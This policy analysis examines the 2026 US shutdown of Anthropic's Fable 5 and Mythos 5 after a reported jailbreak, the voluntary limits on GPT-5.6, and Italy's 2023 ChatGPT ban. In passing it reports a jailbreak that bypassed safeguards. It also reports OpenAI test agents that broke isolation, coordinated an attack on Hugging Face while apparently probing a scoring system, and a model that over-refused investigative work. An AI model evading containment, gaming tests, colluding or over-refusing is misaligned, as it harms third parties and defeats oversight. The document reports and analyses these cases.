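The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari's *Explained* gives the same deadline. Neither account mentions any commitment by the Commerce Department to use the framework.

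## Was the response out of proportion to the risk?

Taking Fable 5 offline at once was defensible if officials were right about the jailbreak, but the order protected almost nobody if Anthropic was right. Either way, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with. The documented losses are smaller than the outcry in June suggested, mainly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

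### Who lost what

No public estimate of the total cost seems to exist. The known losses fell on five groups:

- Customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days but kept Anthropic's other models. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), relaying a Forbes report, said Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June.
- Security teams in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for two weeks if they were on the list of 26 June, and for longer if they weren't.
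- Allied countries lost both models. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British companies had been testing the technology and British hospitals piloting it, according to Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.
- Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks or Fable 5 for 18 days.
- Anthropic lost sales, staff time and some certainty about its future.

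Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", but that many people can't have come to depend on the model in three days. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, concluded that the shutdown was unlikely to have had a substantial impact on business teams, because most companies had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. There were exceptions, such as Legion LegalTech, which called its loss existential.

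The company's lost revenue was probably modest too. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that Anthropic's sales in May were running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, the company's total sales over 18 days would be about $2.3 billion. The two suspended models could have accounted for only part of that, since they were new and customers could keep using the others.

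The loss to security teams is harder to estimate. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives some figures for Mythos Preview, the version that Glasswing partners received in April. He writes that in a single release, the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97 of them.

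That left about 1,500 unpatched flaws. Krikorian says the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and repair flaws, so a two-week break in finding new ones may have done little harm. But a strong model can also help write the repairs. Anthropic said the order didn't affect its other models. If those included Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners lost an upgrade but could keep using the older version.

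### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter had just over 40 signatures that evening, including those of the chief executive of Sophos and a co-founder of Veracode, both security companies. Two days later it had nearly 150.

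The signatories asked the government to lift the restrictions and commit to an open, scientific process for judging AI risks. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They wrote that several other models could do what had alarmed officials, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

The signatories know how security teams work, and their number is hard to dismiss. One of them, Katie Moussouris, had read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request. Most of the others presumably relied on her account and on their own experience with similar models.

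The letter's argument is in tension with itself, though, because if GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 can do what Fable 5 did, the order gave little protection, but defenders could also have switched to those models and lost little. Fable 5 was a limited tool for security work anyway. Security specialists joked about its strict guardrails on launch day, according to the letter, and Stamos told Axios that nobody could give it the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. The letter is more persuasive about Mythos 5, which had no equal for this work if Anthropic's description is right.

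### Which predictions came true?

Many of the harms critics described in June were forecasts. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), experts warned that fear of punishment might lead AI companies to remove abilities that defenders rely on. Moussouris thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was partly right, since the new classifier does block more harmless coding requests. But by October Anthropic was offering verified security professionals versions with fewer blocks, so the company had not given up on supporting defenders.

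The order could also discourage companies from reporting flaws. Amazon told its partner Anthropic, and then the government, about a weakness in Anthropic's product, and within days nobody could use it. Another company might keep such a finding to itself, or tell only the developer. This is plausible, but no published figures show whether it has happened. Anthropic's new reporting programme on HackerOne should encourage independent researchers to report flaws, but it doesn't address a business partner's worries about what officials will do with its findings.

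Several politicians predicted that allies would turn away from American suppliers. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, argued that allied governments would remember the episode. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's programme for selling American AI to allies.

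Some of the apparent reaction began before the order. The European Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and Canada published a national AI strategy with similar aims in the week before the order. Forrester advised clients against simply buying a non-American model, since that replaces one government's control with another's. It recommended testing a fallback model in advance, a much smaller change than leaving American suppliers.

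The most dramatic predictions were financial. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that if the order reflected a lasting policy, frontier models would become unprofitable to develop and perhaps illegal, given how many foreigners work at the leading companies. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank was more careful, saying the order would be bad news for American technology firms if it proved "more than a temporary blip", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). The order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The remaining risk, as Bove notes, is that the government could do it again, which matters to a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

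### The case for acting fast

Engineers can reverse a mistaken shutdown by changing a setting, but the harm from a mistaken delay may be permanent. Taking a model offline doesn't take back working attack code that an attacker has already written with it, stolen files, or a rival model trained on Fable 5's answers. While the facts are unclear, it makes sense to risk the error that can be reversed.

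On 12 June officials also knew less than Anthropic, which had a new product and a share listing to protect. The warning came from one of the company's own investors. Albergotti adds that every AI model so far has been jailbroken, and that nobody, including Anthropic, fully understands how these systems work. In April Anthropic had warned that the fallout from Mythos "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Officials who believed the April warning had good reason to treat a flaw in the safeguards as an emergency.

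Officials had no milder binding power. Christakis reviews the alternatives in *The Anthropic episode* and finds none as readily usable as export control. The Defense Production Act mainly serves to make companies prioritize government orders. The emergency-powers statute would have required the president to declare a national emergency over a threat with a substantial foreign source, and it would have been an awkward basis for cutting off Americans' access.

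Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, a senior White House official told Politico, "our hands were tied". Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The White House also says it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). If so, the company knew officials were considering export controls.

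The timing also helped the government's case. Forrester's point that few businesses had built on Fable 5 is reassuring about the losses, but it also supports stopping a doubtful model early, because the same order six months later would have interrupted far more products. And 18 days is short by the standards of government investigations.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble who criticises much of the process, thinks European authorities would also have faced pressure to act if they had received a credible warning of this kind.

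### The Hugging Face breach

A month later, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This incident plainly did call for a fast stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) mentions it as one of several recent breaches involving advanced AI.

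The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were not supposed to have any contact with one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

Hundreds of agents working at once can do a great deal of damage in an afternoon, so a procedure that needs a day of phone calls, as in June, would be too slow. The breach also makes it harder to argue that officials' concern in June was far-fetched, although they couldn't have relied on it because it happened later.

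But a letter like Lutnick's would not have stopped the attack. The agents were running inside OpenAI's own test, so there was no foreign customer to cut off. The remedy was to halt the test, which OpenAI could do without taking anything away from its users. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Until then, even officials with unlimited legal power would not have known which company to contact.

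In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The warning supports both sides of the June argument. The companies say in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that attacks will soon become more widespread and sophisticated, which is a reason to stop a dangerous model quickly. They also say that AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up for years, and a shutdown takes away some of that help.

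### A rule for choosing between measures

A simple calculation shows when a broad measure is worth its cost. Let X be the expected harm if officials do nothing, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added up. Suppose officials have two options:

- A narrow measure, such as blocking one kind of request, prevents 80% of the harm and costs 10.
- A broad measure, such as switching off the model, prevents 90% of the harm and costs 100.

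In this example with invented numbers, doing nothing leaves a total loss of X. The narrow measure reduces the total to 0.2X + 10, and the broad one reduces it to 0.1X + 100, where the 10 and 100 are the losses each measure causes, including all losses to bystanders.

The narrow measure is better than doing nothing when 0.8X is greater than 10, which means X is above 12.5. The broad measure is better than the narrow one only when X is above 900, because it costs 90 more and prevents only another tenth of the harm.

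The shutdown is better than doing nothing once X is above about 111, but it is worse than the narrow measure until X reaches 900. If X is 300, doing nothing costs 300, the shutdown costs 130 and the narrow measure costs 70. An official who compares the shutdown only with doing nothing will feel justified in choosing it, even though it costs nearly twice as much as the narrow measure.

If no narrow measure is ready, however, 111 is the right threshold. A government that hasn't prepared one will reasonably order the shutdown at about an eighth of the danger that would justify it if a narrow measure were ready.

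Suppose attackers could still do half the harm by using other companies' models. Neither measure could prevent that half, so the benefit of each would halve and every threshold would double.

| Share of the harm that rival models allow anyway | Narrow beats nothing when X is above | Broad beats nothing when X is above | Broad beats narrow when X is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 111 | 900 |
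| 50% | 25 | 222 | 1,800 |
| 90% | 125 | 1,111 | 9,000 |
| All | Never | Never | Never |

Nobody has measured this share for June. Krikorian cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Taken literally, these results would put the share at about two-thirds and triple the thresholds. But a difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance, and Mythos 5 is newer than the Mythos model tested. Krikorian says the competing models haven't been proven equal to Mythos, and that export controls can provide "friction and time".

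Gaining time is worthwhile only if somebody uses it. In June, Anthropic's engineers used it to train a classifier. If they had done nothing, the danger would have been the same on 30 June as on 12 June, apart from whatever rivals had released in between.

The rule is easy to abuse. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing a million gives an X of 1,000, which is enough to justify the shutdown in the first row of the table. Officials can justify almost any shutdown by imagining a large enough disaster, and companies can dismiss the disaster as imaginary whenever they oppose a shutdown. So whoever makes the estimate needs to name a particular harm and explain how the model makes it more likely.

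The calculation of whether a response is proportionate to the risk needs frequent revision. On Friday 12 June officials had Amazon's findings, some phone calls and perhaps intelligence they haven't disclosed. By Monday they had Anthropic's senior technical staff in the building and could have redone the calculation with better numbers.

### Did the order pass the test of proportionality?

The test has three parts: aim, breadth and cost. Lutnick's stated aim was to keep the models away from foreign military intelligence.

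On Anthropic's account (the bottom row of the table above), the order did not achieve its aim, because an intelligence service could have switched to Kimi K2.7. By the same account, the order was also broader than necessary, and even a modest burden was too much, because there was so little harm to prevent.

This account has some support from inside the government. According to Christakis, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved, whom it did not name, later considered the document behind the alarm misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. An order that was reasonable on Friday's information can become disproportionate the following week if officials learn more and leave it in place.

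According to the government, the jailbreak gave any subscriber the full cyber capabilities of Mythos, and a China-linked group may already have had access. If so, the shutdown served the government's aim, because it kept everyone out. The order as written would have served that aim less well, because it restricted access by nationality. Christakis calls nationality a poor proxy for dangerous use, since an American criminal could have kept using the model while a French engineer defending critical infrastructure could not.

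Christakis thinks officials wanted the models offline for everyone and used export control because it was the strongest tool available. He therefore rejects the claim, common in Europe at the time, that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at its allies. Officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, which would have cut off Americans too. If he is right, the total shutdown was roughly what officials wanted, and they have to justify it.

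Taking Fable 5 offline was probably justified on the first night. Nobody had a tested fix, and a weekend offline was a small burden if the danger was as great as officials believed. The case weakens after that, because partial measures become possible. Anthropic might, for example, have sent every programming request to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable 5 available for essays and spreadsheets. Such a crude block would have annoyed programmers, but it should be harder to trick than a filter meant to separate good code requests from bad ones. It isn't clear whether anyone proposed it.

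It is much harder to show that withdrawing Mythos 5 was necessary. Organisations that already had this less restricted model gained nothing new from a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Only the suspicion about China could justify the withdrawal, and a narrower response would have been to remove the suspect organisation, as Anthropic had reportedly done once before. A short stop for everyone might still have been necessary if officials didn't know which partner was the problem or feared there were several, but the public evidence doesn't establish either.

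The government could have taken a still narrower step before the launch. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said a functioning administration would simply have asked Anthropic for more tests or stronger safeguards before release, according to an AFP report in Japan Today. Officials reportedly knew the release date beforehand and had weeks with Mythos. But Amazon found its technique only after the launch, so more testing might not have found the same hole.

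The remaining question is whether the harm the order could prevent outweighs the burden it imposed. If the government's account is correct, the order passes this test for Fable 5, because a widely available cyberweapon could cause far more damage than 18 days without a new product. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how serious the jailbreak was, and the officials who imposed the order have published no evidence for their account.

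### Was Anthropic singled out?

Critics had reason to suspect unequal treatment. The government was already in court with Anthropic, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that the order arrived in a context of "neutral regulatory oversight". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reportedly produce the same results, yet it stayed on sale.

The government can reply that Amazon's report concerned Fable 5 and no other company's model. A food inspector who finds a contaminated batch recalls it without first testing every competitor's. The suspicion about Chinese access was also specific to Anthropic. Officials soon asked OpenAI, too, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

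The request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about powerful models, though it was about a coming release, while Anthropic received an order about a model already in use. If the officials' account is right, Anthropic had also refused a request before the order.

Restricting one company's model is harder to defend once officials have been told that other companies' models pose the same risk. Anthropic and Amazon's chief executive had both made versions of that argument to officials before the letter went out. Officials could have started checking within hours, since anyone can buy access to GPT-5.5. They would have had a good reason to restrict only Fable 5 if the check had shown that it alone was dangerous. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same, restricting one company would have been unfair to Anthropic and of little use against an attacker.

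## Do voluntary arrangements work better than orders?

The voluntary limit on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did much less damage than the June order, mainly because officials asked for it before the model went on sale. This is stronger evidence for acting before a model goes on sale than for asking instead of ordering. OpenAI agreed about two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown what could follow a refusal, and officials published neither a standard nor a reason that anyone could challenge.

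### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy then asked the company to give the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relies on an unnamed source, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

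The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards, not because they had decided to take a stricter approach. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted confirmation that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI's own results make the comparison with Mythos plausible. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much output. But OpenAI also said that Sol found bugs in two web browsers without building a complete working attack on its own, and that the model fell short of the "Critical" level in the company's risk policy.

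The limited preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each one. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* cites a Wired report that may reconcile the two versions. In it, OpenAI executives said they sent officials a list and received feedback on it. The criteria for that feedback were unclear.

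OpenAI complied but objected the same day, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from customers, security teams and partners abroad. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reported that Altman accepted the testing but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

The limit also covered the two cheaper versions. One of them, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy. All three versions had improved at cyber tasks, which may be why officials wanted to limit them all, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a separate reason for each.

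OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His praise deserves some caution because he would need the same officials' goodwill for his next model. Neither side seems to have listed the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

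### How much lighter was the burden?

| | The June order | The GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|
| Who went without | All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone outside about 20 companies |
| For how long | 18 days for Fable 5, and at least 14 for Mythos 5 | 13 days |
| Notice | Hours of calls, then immediate effect | Weeks of talks, although the strictness of the limit surprised OpenAI |
| Reason given | Possible use by foreign military intelligence, without published evidence | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
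| Written decision | A letter, which reporters obtained | None published |

The durations were similar, but the burdens differed. Anthropic's customers had to find where their software used a model that was no longer available, while OpenAI's customers kept using GPT-5.5 as they waited. OpenAI also knew who its 20 partners were, so it never had to sort millions of users by nationality.

The government's limit may have cut off a few people who were already using GPT-5.6. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access to the model. In the text Axios quotes, he doesn't say whether the limit was the cause.

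Most of the difference between voluntary arrangements and orders comes from timing. If Anthropic had voluntarily agreed on 12 June to withdraw Fable 5, its customers would still have lost the model that day. If the Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 before its launch, as the NSA reportedly wanted, nobody would have had to remove it from working software. A fair test would compare a request and an order made at the same stage, but no such pair exists.

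### Why a request is hard to refuse

Officials also began with a request to Anthropic, which declined and received the order that afternoon. OpenAI knew this when it considered its own answer.

At his July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS warned that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" against companies that don't follow the path set out in the executive order of 2 June, S&P Global reported. His warning gave companies a strong reason to treat the voluntary scheme as mandatory.

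Suppose, for illustration, that a two-week delay would cost a developer $20 million and an order like the one in June would cost it $200 million. The developer should accept the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than 10 percentage points. In May 2026 the government had never used export controls to stop access to a model, so a developer might have put that chance at 1% and refused. After 12 June, 20% would have seemed reasonable, giving refusal an expected cost of $40 million, twice the cost of the delay.

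The threat's effectiveness doesn't depend much on whether the order would be lawful, because a developer that expects to lose $200 million before a court rules will take little comfort from winning later. As long as companies prefer to negotiate, the government can use a legally doubtful power to back repeated requests without a judge ever examining it.

Still, there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, which had been working with them on GPT-5.6 since before the June order. The company may have agreed to the limit partly because it expected a short delay and wanted a say in the rules. It described the limit as a short-term step while it helped to develop a "repeatable process" for later models.

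Critics with very different politics have called the wider policy de facto licensing. On the left, the Center for American Progress titled its 2026 piece *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the policy a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. According to Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026), Kessler defended the June controls as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government. That would be a good answer if the standards had followed and developers could read them.

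### What became of the voluntary framework?

The White House announced on Monday 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The executive order classifies the tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

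The next day, officials presented the final text to invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nobody could scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended have since had to rely largely on memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September.

What the public knows of the contents comes mainly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the presentation, gives these details:

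- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and a detailed log of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, instead of a single office.

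The framework's exclusion of open models is odd from a safety point of view. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a check before release is most useful for these models.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for public release. This makes the tests more realistic, because the safeguards will be close to the ones customers get, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

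The missing definitions matter less to OpenAI and Anthropic than to smaller developers. One source told Axios in September that the government essentially tells companies they know when they are making a new frontier model. That may be enough for the few companies that talk to the White House every week. A developer that was not part of those talks can't tell whether its model counts as a frontier model or whom to call, and people in the industry told Semafor that such companies may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

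The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a broader complaint in a post quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Officials have a reasonable case for hiding the tests, since a published threshold would help developers stay just below it. But that doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model, how long each step takes or how a company can dispute a finding.

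The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no published version seems to have appeared by early December. No list of participants is public, and no developer is known to have taken a model through the whole process. GPT-5.6 came out before the framework was finished. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the obvious first candidate because it was the first model to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. Axios mentioned its release in the September report without saying whether it had been through the review. Some reviews may well have taken place in private, but outsiders can't judge whether those worked.

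It is also unclear how much testing the government can do. The Commerce Department's testing centre changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI in the autumn, after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings.

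The same centre has shown that voluntary guidance can be public. On 16 October it joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes advice on shutdown policies, preserving evidence and sharing details with the public. The guidance doesn't cover reviewing models before release, but any developer can read it, including those the White House did not invite.

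### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
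- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The agreement contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the companies don't have to publish their audit results.

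Dates came on 3 December, after the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. Reuters (2026) relayed the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

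The companies "agreed" to hire auditors, but they made a weaker commitment on the board committees, saying only that they "will aim" to have them meet on time. All the dates were still weeks away when the White House published them, so the Accord had not yet produced any results that anyone could check.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI may be more enforceable than its text suggests. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that public promises could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to punish a company that breaks them. The FTC had already opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It would be fairly easy to prove that a company never hired an auditor it had promised to hire, but much harder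 to prove that its controls were not "robust".

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

The Accord is much better suited to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which a developer's own agents attack somebody, than to disputes like the one in June. An outside auditor who already knew Fable 5's safeguards could have been useful on 12 June, but nothing in the Accord obliges officials to consult one, and a company that kept every promise in it could still receive a letter like Lutnick's. Cato, which broadly welcomes the agreement, complains that it doesn't make clear when or on what grounds the government can intervene.

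### Flexibility and recourse

Officials can adjust a request more easily than an order. After agreeing on a list of 20 partners with OpenAI, they could add another with a phone call, and OpenAI expected to add more companies within a week. Officials can also ask for things that export control law may not cover, such as a change to the model itself.

Five Democratic senators were worried about that freedom. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), sent on 3 August, they asked what legal authority officials have for pressing a developer to modify a model, especially when the developer could face export controls, and how officials record such demands under public records law. They also wanted companies to have notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal.

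The senators treated the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as one problem. They argued that customers who can't predict their access to American models will turn to Chinese ones, whether the obstacle is an order or a request. Their evidence is mixed. They cite a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the June order, but share prices rise for many reasons. They also write that the company attacked in July had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because an American model refused too much of the work. That example suggests that informal pressure can do harm too, since developers may tighten their safeguards too far to keep officials happy.

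The June order offered little recourse in practice, but lawyers, members of Congress and Legion LegalTech could at least challenge Lutnick's letter. A company left off the first list for GPT-5.6 had no decision to appeal and may not have known whether OpenAI or the government had excluded it.

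## What do earlier emergency stops show?

Earlier emergency stops worked best when the people who had to obey could tell straight away what to do and what would end the stop. When an Italian regulator stopped ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI knew at once what it had to do, and learned after 12 days what would end the stop. European governments closed their airspace because of volcanic ash in 2010 without knowing how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through, and took five days to settle on a limit. Stock exchanges publish the triggers and lengths of their trading halts in advance, but China dropped its trading-halt rule in the first week of 2016, largely because its two triggers were too close together.

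### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards, according to the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) of Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy. The Garante opened an investigation after press reports of the bug. On 30 March its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until the investigation was over.

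The order went well beyond the bug. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds:

- OpenAI did not tell people what it was doing with their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over.

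The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it was doing to comply. OpenAI blocked users in Italy.

It isn't obvious why this was an emergency. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and the authority could have raised most of these points at any time. Carlo Blengino complained in a mailing-list message, reproduced in Benedetto (2023), that the president had signed alone because the matter was supposedly too urgent for the authority's other members to meet, yet the order contained no explanation of the urgency. The full panel ratified the order on 8 April.

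### Why territory was easier than nationality

Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality to obey the June order selectively. OpenAI needed to know only where each connection came from to block ChatGPT in Italy. The block applied to a German student in Milan but not to an Italian in Munich or anyone else outside Italy.

Some people in Italy could still get through with a VPN, but this mattered less than it would have in June. The Garante was protecting people in Italy from misuse of their data, so someone who evaded the block mainly put their own data at risk. Lutnick was trying to keep out foreign intelligence services, so a spy using a VPN would have defeated his purpose. Restricting access by territory is therefore a good way to protect the people inside it, but a poor way to exclude a determined attacker.

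Even the Italian order was harder to obey fully than it looked. It covered personal data about people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, but a user in Paris could still ask the chatbot about a shopkeeper in Rome, and the block removed nothing from the data OpenAI had used for training. A strict reading of the order might have required OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT everywhere. The Garante seems to have accepted the narrower block, since it later negotiated terms for restoring the service in Italy. A company facing a less accommodating regulator, or criminal penalties, might not have risked blocking only Italian users.

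### Nine conditions with dates

OpenAI's executives met the authority by video on 5 April, and on 6 and 7 April the company wrote that it was willing to cooperate and asked for the order to be lifted. On 11 April the authority set out nine conditions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data |
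| 30 April | Give non-users a way to object to its use of their data |
| 30 April | Give people a way to correct false data about them, or delete it if correction was impossible |
| 30 April | Show users a privacy notice before they signed up |
| 30 April | Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training |
| 30 April | Give users a way to object to training on their data, if it relied on its own "legitimate interest" instead |
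| 30 April | Ask users connecting from Italy for their age |
| 15 May | Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for proper age checks, to start by 30 September |

The authority promised to suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven requirements. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had done so, and a company spokesman announced the same day that the service was back, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

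Italians were without ChatGPT for 29 days, longer than Fable 5's users were without their model. The list of conditions for lifting the stop didn't make it short, but OpenAI knew for the last 17 days what would end it. Anthropic had no such list in June, when different officials named different conditions.

Anyone could check most of the seven conditions by opening OpenAI's website, and the two sides didn't have to agree on how dangerous ChatGPT was. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts the episode as a regulatory success because OpenAI made concrete changes within weeks. But a company can meet a condition on paper without achieving much. The new age check asked for a date of birth, so a 12-year-old could type a false one. OpenAI also told the authority that it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and in the meantime it let those people send requests by email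 or through a form.

The campaign was harder to check, and OpenAI and the authority disagreed over it. OpenAI bought space in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. On 18 May the authority objected that the company had not agreed the content beforehand, and in June it said the plans for newspapers and television were below its expectations.

### What became of the fine

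The investigation continued after the service returned. On 2 November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and promised to appeal, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

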